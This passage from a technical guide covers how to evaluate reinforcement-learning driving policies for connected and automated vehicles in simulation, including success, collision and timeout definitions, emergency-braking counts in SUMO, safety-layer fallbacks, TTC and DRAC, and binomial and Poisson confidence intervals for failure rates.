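More recent learned policies crash far less, but their success rates are still lower than their collision-free rates. At the junction studied by Fang and colleagues, a learned policy had a CAV collision in 0.8% of episodes, which left 99.2% without one, but its success rate was 78.5%.

A freezing rate calculated by subtraction can count delays caused by other vehicles as failures of the tested car. Cao and Yun noticed that other cars sometimes crashed into each other and blocked the road, leaving the tested car to wait until time ran out. It is better to record timeouts directly and note whether the car had a clear path, was stuck behind an obstruction or was still making progress.

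Some papers avoid the confusion by naming or separating the outcomes clearly. *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving* (2026) reports a collision-free rate, the share of episodes that the car completes without a collision. This measure is sensible on an open motorway with no destination, as long as the average speed is reported with it. *Beyond Conservative Automated Driving in Multi-Agent Scenarios via Coupled Model Predictive Control* (2026) divides results at a junction into success, collision and other, with 1,000 episodes per method at each of three difficulty levels. The policy trained by reinforcement learning alone had the lowest success rate and was the only method with a substantial share of "other" outcomes.

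The same paper shows why a change in a rate needs to be labelled as relative or in percentage points. Combining a planner with reinforcement learning raised the planner's success rate by 6.5% and lowered its collision rate by 21.2%. If these were percentage points, timeouts would have had to rise by about 15 points to account for the difference. But the paper attributes the improvement to fewer collisions and fewer timeouts, so the figures are almost certainly relative changes. If nearly all of the planner's failures were collisions, the success rate rose by about five percentage points.

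### When a crash still counts as a success

In *Bootstrapping Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Policies for Autonomous Driving*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2025) trained a car to escape from behind two slow vehicles on a motorway. A trial succeeds if the car overtakes the front vehicle and stays ahead of it for the rest of the episode. The trial still counts as a success if the car crashes or leaves its lane after overtaking, and the crash appears separately in the collision rate.

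One version of Zhang and colleagues' method therefore scored 100% for success and 5% for collisions. Since every trial was a success, every crash must have come after the overtaking, and 95% of trials had a safe overtaking. A standard algorithm without their additions scored 0% on both measures because it stayed behind the slow vehicles. The full method scored 100% for success and 0% for collisions. Zhang and colleagues state their definition openly, but a reader who sees only the success column would rate the version with collisions as equal to the full method.

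Less extreme figures give only a range for the share of trials that were both successful and free of collisions. If the success rate is 80%, the collision rate is 5%, and a trial can count towards both, that share is between 75% and 80%. The range widens as the collision rate rises, so the overlap matters most for the least safe policies.

If a test ends as soon as the car reaches its goal, a policy could cut in sharply at the finish line and cause a crash that the test doesn't record. An evaluation can prevent this by defining success as reaching the goal without a collision and by monitoring the car for a stated distance or time afterward.

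### Seven controllers at one junction

In their main test, Fan and colleagues ran seven controllers, including their own SIGN-MAPPO, for 45 episodes each, with 90 vehicles per episode. The completion rate is the share of all generated vehicles that leave the junction within the episode, and the collision rate is the share involved in a recorded collision. Crossing time is measured from the start of the 55 m approach zone to the far side of the junction.

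| Controller | How it decides | Completed | Collided | Mean crossing time, finishers only | Mean with 600 s per unfinished vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIGN-MAPPO | Learned, with shared intentions and a safety layer | 97.53% | 0.10% | 35.28 s | 49 s |
| Mixed-Traffic Controller | Learned, adapted from earlier work | 92.56% | 0.00% | 52.89 s | 94 s |
| Conflict-TTC | Rule: the lower-priority car stops if arrival times are too close | 100.00% | 0.20% | 97.47 s | 97 s |
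| FCFS-Priority | Rule: first come, first served | 92.30% | 1.17% | 58.18 s | 100 s |
| MLP-MAPPO | Learned, without route conflicts or intentions | 74.64% | 3.89% | 31.13 s | 175 s |
| Attn-MAPPO | Learned, with attention to nearby vehicles | 73.04% | 6.68% | 30.00 s | 184 s |
| All-Go | Every CAV always goes | 70.02% | 6.56% | 30.37 s | 201 s |

The last column follows from the published figures and gives each unfinished vehicle the full length of the episode.

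No controller is best on every measure. Conflict-TTC cleared every vehicle but took almost three times as long as SIGN-MAPPO. All-Go is a useful baseline because it makes no decisions. Attn-MAPPO's completion rate was only three percentage points higher than All-Go's, and it had slightly more collisions, so its training achieved very little in this test.

With Conflict-TTC, 100% of vehicles completed although 0.20% collided, so a vehicle can crash and still count as completed. This overlap between completion and collision also occurred in the stress test with abrupt human manoeuvres. It makes little difference for SIGN-MAPPO, because the share of vehicles that finished without a collision must lie between 97.43% and 97.53%.

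These rates are per vehicle, and the share of episodes with a collision can be much higher. SIGN-MAPPO's 0.10% is about four of the 4,050 vehicles, probably from two crashes involving two cars each. If those crashes happened in separate episodes, 4.4% of episodes contained a collision. Conflict-TTC's 0.20% is about eight vehicles, and a difference of four vehicles is too small to rank the two systems. All-Go's 6.56% is about six vehicles in an average episode, so collisions may have occurred in nearly every episode.

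SIGN-MAPPO left about 100 vehicles unfinished, but the share of episodes it cleared completely is unknown. That share would be zero if the unfinished vehicles were spread over all 45 episodes, or 95.6% (43 of 45) if they were all in two badly jammed episodes. Publishing the number of unfinished vehicles in each episode would allow readers to calculate it.

### Average times that leave out unfinished vehicles

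The three controllers that completed fewer than 75% of vehicles have the three shortest mean crossing times in the table. Fan and colleagues point out that this is because the mean covers only vehicles that finish. A vehicle stuck at the junction until the end of the episode is left out of the average, however long it has waited.

Averaging crossing times over successful cars only creates a selection effect, because the cars a controller fails to get through are left out of its average. For example, one controller gets eight cars through an easy crossing in 20 seconds each and two cars through a hard one in 60 seconds each, for a mean of 28 seconds. A second controller also takes 20 seconds for each easy crossing but never gets the two hard cases through, so its mean is 20 seconds. The second controller appears faster even though it handled no car faster than the first.

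Averaging crossing time over only the vehicles that finish can also hide the benefit of a component. When Fan and colleagues stopped their CAVs from exchanging intentions, the mean crossing time barely changed, from 35.28 to 35.85 seconds. But completion fell from 97.53% to 90.77%, so the share of unfinished vehicles almost quadrupled. If each unfinished vehicle is counted as taking 600 seconds, the mean rises from 49 to 88 seconds.

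One remedy is to give every unfinished vehicle the time limit as its time, as in the last column of the table. If a share q of vehicles finishes with a mean time m, and the time limit is T, the corrected mean is

q·m + (1 − q)·T

For Attn-MAPPO this is 0.7304 × 30.00 + 0.2696 × 600 = 184 seconds, which moves it from first place to sixth. Fang and colleagues build the same correction into their measure of delay, which is the time a vehicle took minus the time it would need at the speed limit. They count a vehicle that never finishes as taking the episode's full time limit. At their junction, the time limit is 60 seconds and the speed limit is 8 m/s. A car with an 80 m route that finishes after 25 seconds has a delay of 15 seconds, and one that never finishes has a delay of 50 seconds.

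The corrected mean depends on the value of T. Using 600 seconds overstates the wait of vehicles that arrived late in the episode, but this does not affect the main result, since any value above about 51 seconds puts SIGN-MAPPO ahead of the three controllers with the shortest published times. The order of the next three controllers is more sensitive to T. At 700 seconds, Conflict-TTC would rank ahead of the Mixed-Traffic Controller.

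The median can be reported without choosing a crossing time for unfinished vehicles. The evaluator ranks all vehicles by crossing time, places the unfinished ones last and reports the time of the middle vehicle. This works whenever more than half of the vehicles finish. The time within which 90% of vehicles cross is more sensitive to jams, and the evaluator reports it as "not reached" for a controller that completes only 75%. A graph of the share of vehicles through the junction against time since arrival shows all of these figures.

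Comparing two controllers only on vehicles that finish under both still leaves out the hard cases. Average episode length can also mislead. Lifshits and colleagues end an episode at the first collision, so in a test like theirs a controller that crashes early has short episodes and could seem quick.

Vehicles that arrive just before an episode ends need separate treatment, since even a perfect controller could not get them through. The evaluator can stop adding vehicles early enough to give each one the same time to get through, and measure that time from when the vehicle was due to enter, so that waiting outside a jammed network counts.

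### A definition to copy

An evaluator can fill in the gaps below and publish the result with the scores.

> The success rate covers … (all vehicles, or CAVs only), and its denominator is every such vehicle scheduled to enter, including any that never entered. A vehicle succeeds if it passes … (finish line) within … s of its scheduled entry and does not collide, leave the road or … (other violations) before it is … m beyond the finish line. A vehicle's first failure decides its category: collision, off-road (more than … m outside the lane), violation or timeout. A timeout is a standstill if the vehicle moved less than … m in its last … s. A vehicle that the simulator moves or removes without a collision counts as a separate kind of failure. The per-vehicle rate is successful vehicles divided by scheduled vehicles, pooled over all episodes (… of … vehicles). The per-episode rate is the share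 of episodes in which every covered vehicle succeeds (… of … episodes). Crossing time runs from scheduled entry to the finish line, and a vehicle that does not succeed counts as … s in the mean and ranks last in the median. The scores describe the policy … (with or without) its safety layer.

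## Counting emergency braking

The number of emergency braking events in a test depends on how the evaluator defines them. Suppose five cars brake with peak decelerations of 3.2, 4.6, 4.8, 5.1 and 7.9 m/s². A threshold of 4.5 m/s² gives four events, and one of 5 m/s² gives two. A full definition also states how long the braking must last, when two bursts of braking count as one event, which vehicles are included and how much driving the count covers.

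### Choosing the threshold

A car that brakes at 5 m/s² loses 18 km/h every second. Two United Nations regulations use this value. UN Regulation 152, on automatic emergency braking in cars and vans, requires the system to demand at least 5.0 m/s² from the brakes when it detects an imminent collision. UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, classes any deceleration demand above 5.0 m/s² as an emergency manoeuvre. When a driver fails to take back control and the car has to stop itself, Regulation 157 normally limits the demand to 4.0 m/s².

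Regulation 157 is the better model for counting because it separates emergency braking from ordinary braking, while Regulation 152 sets a minimum braking strength. Both refer to the deceleration that the system demands. On a wet road, a system may demand 6 m/s² when the car can achieve only 4 m/s², so the evaluator has to state whether the count uses demanded or achieved deceleration.

Research papers can use much lower thresholds. *Driving-Policy Adaptive Safeguard for Autonomous Vehicles Using Reinforcement Learning* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2020) counts braking at 2.3 m/s² or more as a hard brake. Its simulated car could not brake harder than 4 m/s², so a threshold of 5 m/s² would have given zero events for every system tested.

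| Threshold | Where it comes from | Events in the five-car example |
|---|---|---|
| 2.3 m/s² | Hard brake as defined by Cao and colleagues | 5 |
| 4.5 m/s² | Ordinary braking limit of a passenger car in SUMO | 4 |
| 5.0 m/s² | UN Regulations 152 and 157 | 2 |
| 9.0 m/s² | SUMO's braking warning with default settings | 0 |

Evaluators can publish the peak deceleration of every braking manoeuvre above about 2 m/s² so that readers can count events at whatever threshold they need.

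### From a speed record to a count

In a simulation with time step Δt, a car's deceleration in step t is

b_t = (v_(t−1) − v_t) / Δt

where v is its speed. Suppose b takes the values 5.2, 5.4, 4.9, 5.3 and 5.1 m/s² in five steps of 0.1 s, and the threshold is 5 m/s². Four steps exceed it, and they form two unbroken stretches, but the car braked only once. A merging rule deals with this by joining stretches that are less than, say, 0.5 s apart.

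A minimum duration, for example 0.2 s, removes single-step spikes, which are common with policies that can switch between stopping and going ten times a second. Merging has to come before this filter. With the values 5.2, 4.9, 5.3, 4.9 and 5.1, applying the minimum duration first deletes all three short stretches and leaves no event. Merging first gives one event lasting half a second.

A long time step can also hide emergency braking. A car that brakes at 7.9 m/s² for 0.4 s and at 2 m/s² for the next 0.6 s has an average deceleration of 4.4 m/s² over the full second. At SUMO's default step of 1 s, this braking would fall below thresholds of both 4.5 and 5 m/s².

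Sudden drops in speed can have causes other than braking. A collision changes the cars' speeds on impact, so the record of an event has to end at first contact. The evaluator also leaves out any step in which the simulator itself moves or stops a vehicle.

The last part of the definition is exposure, the amount of driving over which events are counted. Suppose a junction test has 100 episodes with 20 CAVs each, every CAV drives 0.5 km, and there are 12 events. That is 0.12 events per episode, 6 per 1,000 vehicles or 12 per 1,000 km. If the evaluator lengthens the approach roads so that every CAV drives 1 km, the rate per 1,000 km falls to 6, although the junction is as dangerous as before. Events per vehicle work better for a junction or merge, where the danger is concentrated in one place, and events per 1,000 km work better for continuous motorway driving.

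### What SUMO's emergency outputs record

In SUMO, "emergency" can refer to a vehicle setting, a counter of stops or a braking warning. With default settings, none of these counts braking events above 5 m/s².

SUMO's *Definition of Vehicles, Vehicle Types, and Routes* defines the `emergencyDecel` setting as the hardest braking physically possible for the vehicle, with a default of 9.0 m/s². SUMO's documentation is inconsistent about this default. In the list of command-line options it depends on the vehicle class, while the safety page gives it the same value as `decel`, the limit for ordinary braking. If the safety page were right, a passenger car with default settings could never brake harder than 4.5 m/s², and a count at 5 m/s² would always be zero. It is safest to set `emergencyDecel` explicitly and then read it back from the running simulation with `traci.vehicle.getEmergencyDecel`.

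The counter, `emergencyStops`, appears in the statistics file next to the number of collisions. The source code in SUMO's *code coverage report* shows that it counts vehicles that would otherwise overrun the end of their lane, for example at a red light or because the lane does not connect to the next road on their route. SUMO places such a vehicle at the end of the lane and sets its speed and acceleration to zero. The counter does not include a car that brakes at 8 m/s² behind a queue. The SUMO documentation describes it only as the number of emergency stops performed, which sounds like a count of hard braking.

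These artificial stops can also distort the evaluator's own separate count of emergency braking. A script that reads the vehicle's acceleration after the step will return zero, but one that calculates deceleration from the change in speed may return 100 m/s² if the car was travelling at 10 m/s and the step is 0.1 s. The evaluator should record these stops as a separate type of failure and exclude them from the braking count.

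SUMO's *code coverage report* also shows the code that writes the statistics file. That code includes a third safety counter, `emergencyBraking`, which the documentation does not list. Its name suggests that it counts braking warnings. A short test with one deliberately hard stop will show what it does in the installed version.

SUMO has printed braking warnings since version 1.1.0. SUMO's release notes for 2018 define a severity that is 0 at the ordinary limit and 1 at the emergency limit, which corresponds to

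severity = (b − decel) / (emergencyDecel − decel)

The default warning threshold is 1, so with limits of 4.5 and 9 m/s², a car braking at 7.9 m/s² (severity 0.76) triggers no warning. A 2021 reply in the sumo-dev mailing list thread *Emergency braking console message* confirms that the warning appears only at the emergency limit, although any braking between the two limits indicates a critical situation.

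To get a warning at 5 m/s², the user has to set `--emergencydecel.warning-threshold` to 0.5/4.5, or about 0.11. The options page describes the threshold as a fraction of the emergency braking capability, but a user who took that literally would enter 5/9, or 0.56, and get warnings only from about 7 m/s².

Warnings can also have causes unrelated to the driving policy. According to the SUMO safety page, cars brake very hard when a yellow light is too short for the speed of the traffic.

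To count events, the evaluator can log every vehicle's speed and calculate the deceleration. SUMO can also attach a recording device, described in *SSM Device*, to chosen vehicles. The device logs the braking rate at every step, recording 0 while the vehicle accelerates. The evaluator can apply the threshold, minimum duration and merging rule afterwards.

### Finding the source of the braking

A policy, its safety layer, a human driver and the test script can all cause hard braking. To tell these causes apart, the evaluator has to log the policy's command, the command after the safety layer has acted, and the deceleration of every vehicle.

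| Source | How it appears in the log | How to report it |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | The policy's own command exceeds the threshold | As the policy's event |
| Safety layer | The policy's command is below the threshold and the layer's command is above it | As a safety-layer event |
| Human driver forced to brake by a CAV | A human-driven car exceeds the threshold just after a CAV cuts in, crosses its path or brakes in front of it | As an event imposed on others |
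| Lead vehicle braking as part of the test | The test script ordered the braking | Left out, with reactions to it listed separately |

Counting only braking by CAVs misses the emergency braking they force on human drivers. A CAV that cuts into a small gap may never brake, while the driver behind has to brake at 6 m/s². Its policy would then look smoother than one that waits for a larger gap. The SUMO device helps identify these events because it labels each encounter, with separate codes for cases where another vehicle is following the CAV or will reach the merging point after it. Setting its `exclude-conflict-types` option to "foe" removes these cases from the output.

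Human drivers also brake hard because of one another. To find out how much of their hard braking the CAVs cause, the evaluator can rerun the same traffic with a human-driver model in place of the policy and compare the two counts.

Scripted braking can account for most of the emergency-braking events counted. In *How to Brake?* (Wang, Sidorenko and Thunberg, 2025), three connected vehicles drive in a line, and every episode starts with the first one braking as hard as it can. The third does the same after a radio delay, and only the middle vehicle follows a learned policy. If the braking limits of the first and third vehicles are above the threshold for emergency braking, those two vehicles add two events per episode to the count, however well the middle one drives.

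### Counting what a safety layer does

Braking by a safety layer needs its own category, as the planner of Han and colleagues shows. The planner's policy chooses whether to keep the lane, change left or change right. A separate check treats an action as safe if it keeps the car more than a set distance from the nearest vehicles ahead. If the chosen action fails, the check tries the others, and the planner makes an emergency stop only when none is safe.

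The policy cannot choose an emergency stop, since it is not one of the three actions. But the policy can be partly responsible for one, because its earlier choices may have led the car into a place with no safe way out. Training discourages such choices indirectly, by including in the reward a comfort score for each vehicle, which is 3 for keeping the lane with little acceleration, 1 for changing lane and 0 during an emergency stop.

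An evaluator of such a planner needs to count separately how often the check replaced the policy's action, how often it ordered an emergency stop, and how often the car braked harder than the threshold. An emergency stop from walking pace may add to the second count but not the third.

*Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles* reports fallbacks, which are switches to a backup manoeuvre that brakes the vehicle to a standstill along its route. Its new safety filter had 3.3 fallbacks per 1,000 agent-steps, compared with 65.7 for an older method, model predictive shielding. There were no collisions with either method in 60 one-minute runs, while the same policies without a filter collided 1.39 times per kilometre.

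An agent-step is one vehicle driving for one time step, here 0.1 s, so 1,000 agent-steps are 100 seconds of driving by one vehicle. A backup manoeuvre that lasts two seconds counts as 20 fallbacks, so the measure is closer to a share of driving time than to a number of events. Vehicles spent about 0.2 seconds of every minute in the backup manoeuvre with the new filter and about 3.9 seconds with shielding.

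Part of this difference comes from what counts as a fallback. Shielding either accepts the policy's command or replaces it with the backup, so every intervention counts as a fallback. The new filter first looks for a safe command close to the policy's, and that command can include some extra braking without counting as a fallback. The vehicles could brake at up to 6 m/s², so the fallback figures don't show how often each system exceeded 5 m/s².

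A low fallback count is also weak evidence that a filter is robust. Another backup-based filter in the study had 3.3 fallbacks per 1,000 agent-steps and no collisions, just like the new one. But in 14 of its 60 runs, and in none of the new filter's, vehicles reached a state from which the braking manoeuvre would no longer have kept the required clearances.

An evaluator can also usefully report how much the filter changes the vehicle's acceleration on average, which would include the small corrections that a fallback count leaves out. The same study uses a similar measure during part of training, when it penalises the policy in proportion to how much the filter changes acceleration and steering.

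### Time to collision and required deceleration

Surrogate safety measures indicate danger without a crash having occurred. Two common ones describe a car that is closing in on a slower car ahead. Time to collision (TTC) is the time until they touch if both keep their present speeds. The deceleration rate to avoid a crash (DRAC) is the constant braking that would just prevent contact if the car ahead keeps its speed. With s as the gap between them and Δv as the difference in speed,

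TTC = s / Δv

DRAC = Δv² / (2s)

Suppose a car at 50 km/h is 15 m behind one at 20 km/h. The speed difference is 30 km/h, or 8.33 m/s, so TTC is 15/8.33 = 1.8 s and DRAC is 8.33²/30 = 2.3 m/s². That is gentle braking, but it is only enough if the car brakes at once. If the car reacts after one second, the gap has shrunk to 6.67 m and the required deceleration is 8.33²/13.3 = 5.2 m/s². In SUMO's device, the version with a reaction time is called MDRAC, and the default reaction time is one second.

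The device records an encounter as a conflict when TTC falls below 3.0 s or DRAC rises above 3.0 m/s², unless the user changes these thresholds. The example meets the TTC threshold but not the DRAC threshold, so the two measures can produce different counts from the same traffic.

For crossing routes, SUMO first estimates the time t_A at which the first vehicle will leave the area where the routes cross. The second vehicle, at speed v_B and distance d_B from that area, then needs a deceleration of

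DRAC = 2(v_B − d_B/t_A) / t_A

to arrive just as the first one leaves.

TTC is undefined when the car behind is no faster than the one ahead, so two cars driving at 100 km/h only 2 m apart have no TTC. DRAC is too low if the car ahead is braking. SUMO's device ignores sideways conflicts between neighbouring lanes, and its DRAC calculation for merging traffic is incomplete. It also tracks other vehicles only within 50 m by default. A car approaching a stationary queue at 100 km/h covers that distance in 1.8 s, so the device does not record the moment when TTC falls below 3 s. A range of at least 84 m would include it.

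Surrogate measures complement a count of braking responses by describing the situation the car was in. Hard braking after a high DRAC suggests that the car reacted to a real danger, but if DRAC stayed low for every nearby vehicle, the braking was probably needless.

### Whether fewer events mean safer driving

A policy that never brakes has no emergency braking events but many crashes. The study by Cao and colleagues provides a less obvious example. They let a fixed car-following rule drive a car on a simulated motorway and compared two safeguards that could take over from it. One assumed the worst possible behaviour from nearby cars. The other, which was learned, simulated many possible continuations and intervened only when the rule was likely to fail. They tested each safeguard in 15,000 drives of up to 30 seconds among aggressive drivers, who followed at time gaps of 0.3 to 0.5 seconds.

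| | Worst-case safeguard | Learned safeguard | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard brakes (2.3 m/s² or more) | 687 | 28 | −96% |
| Lane changes by the safeguard | about 6 | about 340 | |
| All interventions per 1,000 km | 96.3 | 51.0 | −47% |
| Collisions | 66 | 43 | −35% |

Hard braking fell by a factor of about 25, but about two thirds of the collisions remained. The learned safeguard mostly steered around danger where the worst-case safeguard braked, so the braking count alone would overstate the improvement in safety.

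Each collision ended the drive, so the 43 collisions happened in 43 different drives. The 28 hard brakes can have occurred in at most 28 of those drives, so in at least 15 the car crashed without having braked hard at any point.

Cao and colleagues give the worst-case safeguard's collision rate as 8.2 per 1,000 km, but this is wrong, because 66 collisions in 7,194 km is a rate of 9.2. The other rates in the comparison match the counts. The reported 34.8% reduction in collisions also fits a fall from 9.2 to the learned safeguard's 6.0, whereas a fall from 8.2 would be only 27%.

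In another comparison, both safeguards could only brake. Hard brakes fell from 666 to 420. Collisions fell from 61 to 54, a difference small enough to be chance. The two counts did not fall in proportion even though both safeguards used the same type of intervention.

The results also depend on the test traffic. With the worst-case safeguard, a more human-like driving rule that changed lanes had 1,227 hard brakes and 106 collisions, far more than the car-following rule. When Cao and colleagues reweighted the collisions to match the mix of situations in ordinary traffic, the human-like rule had fewer collisions than the car-following rule, at 2.2 against 4.1 per million kilometres. They did not reweight the hard brakes, so the braking counts apply only to the aggressive traffic.

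Braking as hard as possible can even cause a crash. Wang and colleagues gave their learned policy this problem to solve. Suppose three cars drive at 20 m/s with 10 m between them. The first and third can brake at 6 m/s² and the second at 9 m/s². The first brakes at once, the second 0.1 s later and the third 0.2 s later. If the second car brakes fully, it stops after 24.2 m, 19 m behind the first. The third needs 37.3 m to stop but has only 34.2 m, so it hits the second. If the second car brakes at 6 m/s² instead, it stops after 35.3 m, and all three cars stop about 8 m apart. If emergency braking is counted at a threshold of 5 m/s², the count is three in both cases.

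Wang and colleagues trained their policy to minimise harm, which they calculate from the vehicles' masses and the square of their relative speed at impact. They combined it with an earlier method that uses formulas to choose one constant deceleration for the middle car. The combination was more reliable than the learned policy alone and reduced harm compared with the formulas alone. Because every episode is an emergency, the number and severity of collisions are better measures of such a policy than the number of hard brakes.

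### Reporting needless braking

Emergency braking is sometimes needed to prevent a crash, so the evaluator reports collisions and needless emergency braking alongside the total number of emergency braking events. To identify needless events, the evaluator reruns the simulation from a moment shortly before each one, limiting the car to gentle braking of, say, 3 m/s². If the car still avoids a collision by a stated margin, the hard braking was needless. SUMO can save its state at regular intervals for this purpose, but the user has to turn on `--save-state.rng`, which is off by default. Otherwise, the other drivers' random behaviour may differ in the rerun.

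This test can miss useful braking because the simulated human drivers also react. If the CAV brakes gently in the replay and the driver behind or beside it has to brake hard to prevent a crash, the replay ends without a collision even though the original braking was useful. The test therefore has to include the other vehicles' braking as well.

Suppose policy A has 40 emergency braking events, 35 of them unnecessary, and 2 collisions. Policy B has 10 events, all necessary, and 9 collisions. B has fewer events and a smoother ride, but A is probably safer. A's developers could try to reduce the unnecessary braking, while B's would have to find out why it fails to brake when it should.

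### Hard braking and crashes on real roads

Studies of human drivers find a link between harsh driving and crashes. In *Do Elevated Gravitational-Force Events While Driving Predict Crashes and Near Crashes?*, Simons-Morton, Zhang and colleagues (2012) recorded 42 newly licensed teenage drivers in Virginia for 18 months. They counted hard stops together with rapid starts and sharp turns. Drivers with higher rates of these events had more crashes and near-crashes, with a correlation of 0.60.

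That correlation leaves almost two thirds of the variation between drivers unexplained, since 0.60² is 0.36. It may also overstate the link with actual crashes, because a near-crash usually involves hard braking or swerving and so tends to be counted in both measures.

The link may also be weaker or different for automated vehicles. A person who often brakes hard is probably noticing hazards late or following too closely, whereas a safety layer may brake hard because its designers built it for the worst case. In the main comparison by Cao and colleagues, the worst-case safeguard had about ten hard brakes per collision, and the learned safeguard had fewer than one. Estimating crash rates from braking would therefore require a separate conversion factor for each combination of policy, safety layer and traffic, and finding that factor requires counting collisions anyway.

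## Choosing the number of repeated test runs for one trained policy

A test of one trained policy covers only a sample of the traffic the policy could meet, so the measured failure rate differs by chance from the true rate, which is the share of failures over an unlimited number of episodes under the same test conditions. More episodes bring the measured rate closer to the true rate, provided the policy's weights stay fixed. Training programs often log a running average over recent episodes, but *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?* (2026), a study of policies that play computer-generated video games, points out that this average mixes results from several versions of a policy and doesn't describe any one of them.

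Each episode also needs its own evaluation seed. According to SUMO's *Randomness* page, the simulator uses the seed 23423 by default. A script that starts SUMO 1,000 times without setting `--seed` can therefore simulate the same drive 1,000 times. The `--random` option takes the seed from the system clock, which gives different drives but makes a failure hard to reproduce.

### Confidence intervals for a failure rate

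If the episodes are independent and each one fails with probability p, the number of failures X in n episodes follows the binomial distribution:

P(X = k) = n! / (k!(n − k)!) · p^k · (1 − p)^(n−k)

This formula can be used to calculate an exact 95% confidence interval for the failure rate p from the observed number of failures x. The upper limit is the value of p at which the probability of x or fewer failures is 2.5%. The lower limit is the value at which the probability of x or more failures is 2.5%. Intervals calculated this way contain the true rate in at least 95% of tests.

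Two failures in 100 episodes and 20 failures in 1,000 both give a measured rate of 2%. The exact 95% confidence interval for the true failure rate is about 0.2% to 7.0% for the smaller test and 1.2% to 3.1% for the larger one. Halving the interval's width takes about four times as many episodes, because the width shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of episodes.

Many textbooks give a simpler formula, the Wald interval, which is p̂ ± 1.96·√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), where p̂ is the measured rate. For two failures in 100 episodes, it runs from −0.7% to 4.7%, which includes impossible negative rates and leaves out plausible rates near 7%. With no failures, its width is zero. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, found that this interval is unreliable even where textbooks call it safe. One of the intervals they recommend for small samples is the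 Wilson interval, which gives 0.6% to 7.0% here. The exact interval is often a little wider than necessary, which is acceptable when the failures are crashes.

Readers need the counts to calculate an interval. *Human-aligned Safe Reinforcement Learning for Highway On-Ramp Merging in Dense Traffic* (2025) reports a collision rate of 0.05 in medium traffic and explains it as 2 collisions in 400 runs. But 2/400 is 0.005 (0.5%), so the count is more informative than the published rate. The exact interval for that count is 0.06% to 1.8%.

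### Tests without a failure

A policy with failure rate p gets through n independent episodes without failing with probability (1 − p)^n. The highest rate that still fits a perfect score, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this probability 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. A perfect score in 100 episodes is therefore consistent with a true failure rate of up to 3%, and a perfect score in 1,000 with a rate of up to 0.3%. The evaluation function in *Evaluation Helper*, part of the common reinforcement-learning library Stable-Baselines3, runs 10 episodes by default, so a perfect score there is consistent with a failure rate of up to 26%.

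Drug trials have the same problem when no participant experiences a particular side effect. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulators require the 3/n rule to set an upper limit on the risk of that side effect.

This bound puts the whole 5% error on one side. The two-sided exact interval from the previous section puts only 2.5% on that side, so its upper limit is about 3.7/n (the exact value is 3.6% after 100 episodes without a failure). Evaluators can use either if they state which one.

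The same reasoning gives the number of episodes needed to show, with one-sided 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below a target. A test that allows one or two failures needs more episodes than one that allows none.

| Target failure rate | Episodes with no failures | Episodes with one failure | Episodes with two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
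| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 | 6,294 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 47,437 | 62,956 |

A policy needs a true failure rate well below the 1% target to have a good chance of passing. A policy with a true rate of 0.5% completes 299 episodes without a failure only 22% of the time, and one with a true rate of 0.1% does so 74% of the time. An evaluator who expects a policy to be only slightly better than the target should plan a longer test that allows some failures.

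The evaluator has to choose the column before the test starts. Suppose the evaluator plans 299 episodes with no failures allowed, but extends the test to 473 episodes after one failure and to 628 after a second. A policy with a true failure rate of exactly 1% would pass at one of these three stages about 9% of the time, instead of the intended 5%. Starting again after a failure and counting only the new episodes is worse, because any policy that sometimes succeeds will eventually produce a long enough run of successes.

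### Intervals for braking counts

An episode can contain several emergency braking events, so the binomial model does not fit their number. If events occur independently and at a constant average rate, the count follows a Poisson distribution. With μ as the expected number of events in the whole test,

P(X = x) = e^(−μ) · μ^x / x!

The limits of the exact interval are again the values of μ at which a count at least this high, or at most this low, would have a probability of 2.5%. McMaster University's *Confidence Intervals for the Mean of a Poisson Distribution* gives the lower limit as half the 2.5% point of a chi-square distribution with 2x degrees of freedom, and the upper limit as half the 97.5% point of one with 2(x + 1), where x is the count. Most statistics programs can calculate both.

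| Events observed | 95% interval for the expected number |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 3.7 |
| 1 | 0.03 to 5.6 |
| 2 | 0.2 to 7.2 |
| 4 | 1.1 to 10.2 |
| 12 | 6.2 to 21.0 |

Dividing the limits by the exposure turns them into rates. For example, twelve emergency braking events in 1,000 km give an interval of 6.2 to 21.0 events per 1,000 km. Patil and Kulkarni (2012), in *Comparison of Confidence Intervals for the Poisson Mean*, compared 19 ways of calculating such intervals. They recommend the exact method, among others, when nothing is known about the true mean, and advise against ever using the simple formula x ± 1.96·√x. For four events, that formula gives 0.1 to 7.9, and its upper limit is more than two events below the exact one.

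Braking events are often not independent, because when one car stops abruptly, several cars behind it may have to brake hard too. An evaluator can check for this by comparing the variance of the counts per episode with their mean, since the two are equal in a Poisson distribution. If the 12 events were spread over 12 of 100 episodes, the variance would be close to the mean of 0.12. If six happened in each of two episodes, the variance would be 0.71, about six times the mean. The Poisson interval for 12 events would then be far too narrow, because the test would contain only two incidents.

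### Vehicles in the same episode

Collisions and timeouts also cluster, because crashes and jams affect several vehicles at once. Treating 45 episodes of 90 vehicles as 4,050 independent trials therefore overstates how much the test has measured. A standard correction estimates the effective number of vehicles as

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where n is the total number of vehicles, m is the number per episode and ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of two vehicles in the same episode. With ρ = 0.01, the 4,050 vehicles are worth about 2,140 independent ones. With ρ = 0.1, they are worth about 410. Even a correlation of 0.01 matters here because each vehicle shares its episode with 89 others. Collisions that always involve exactly two cars produce a correlation of about this size.

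Failures do not always cluster strongly within scenarios. In *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025), at least one vehicle collided, left the road or missed its goal in 896 of 10,000 test scenarios, and almost all of those 896 had only one failure. How strongly failures cluster depends on the traffic and the policy, so it has to be estimated from the test data.

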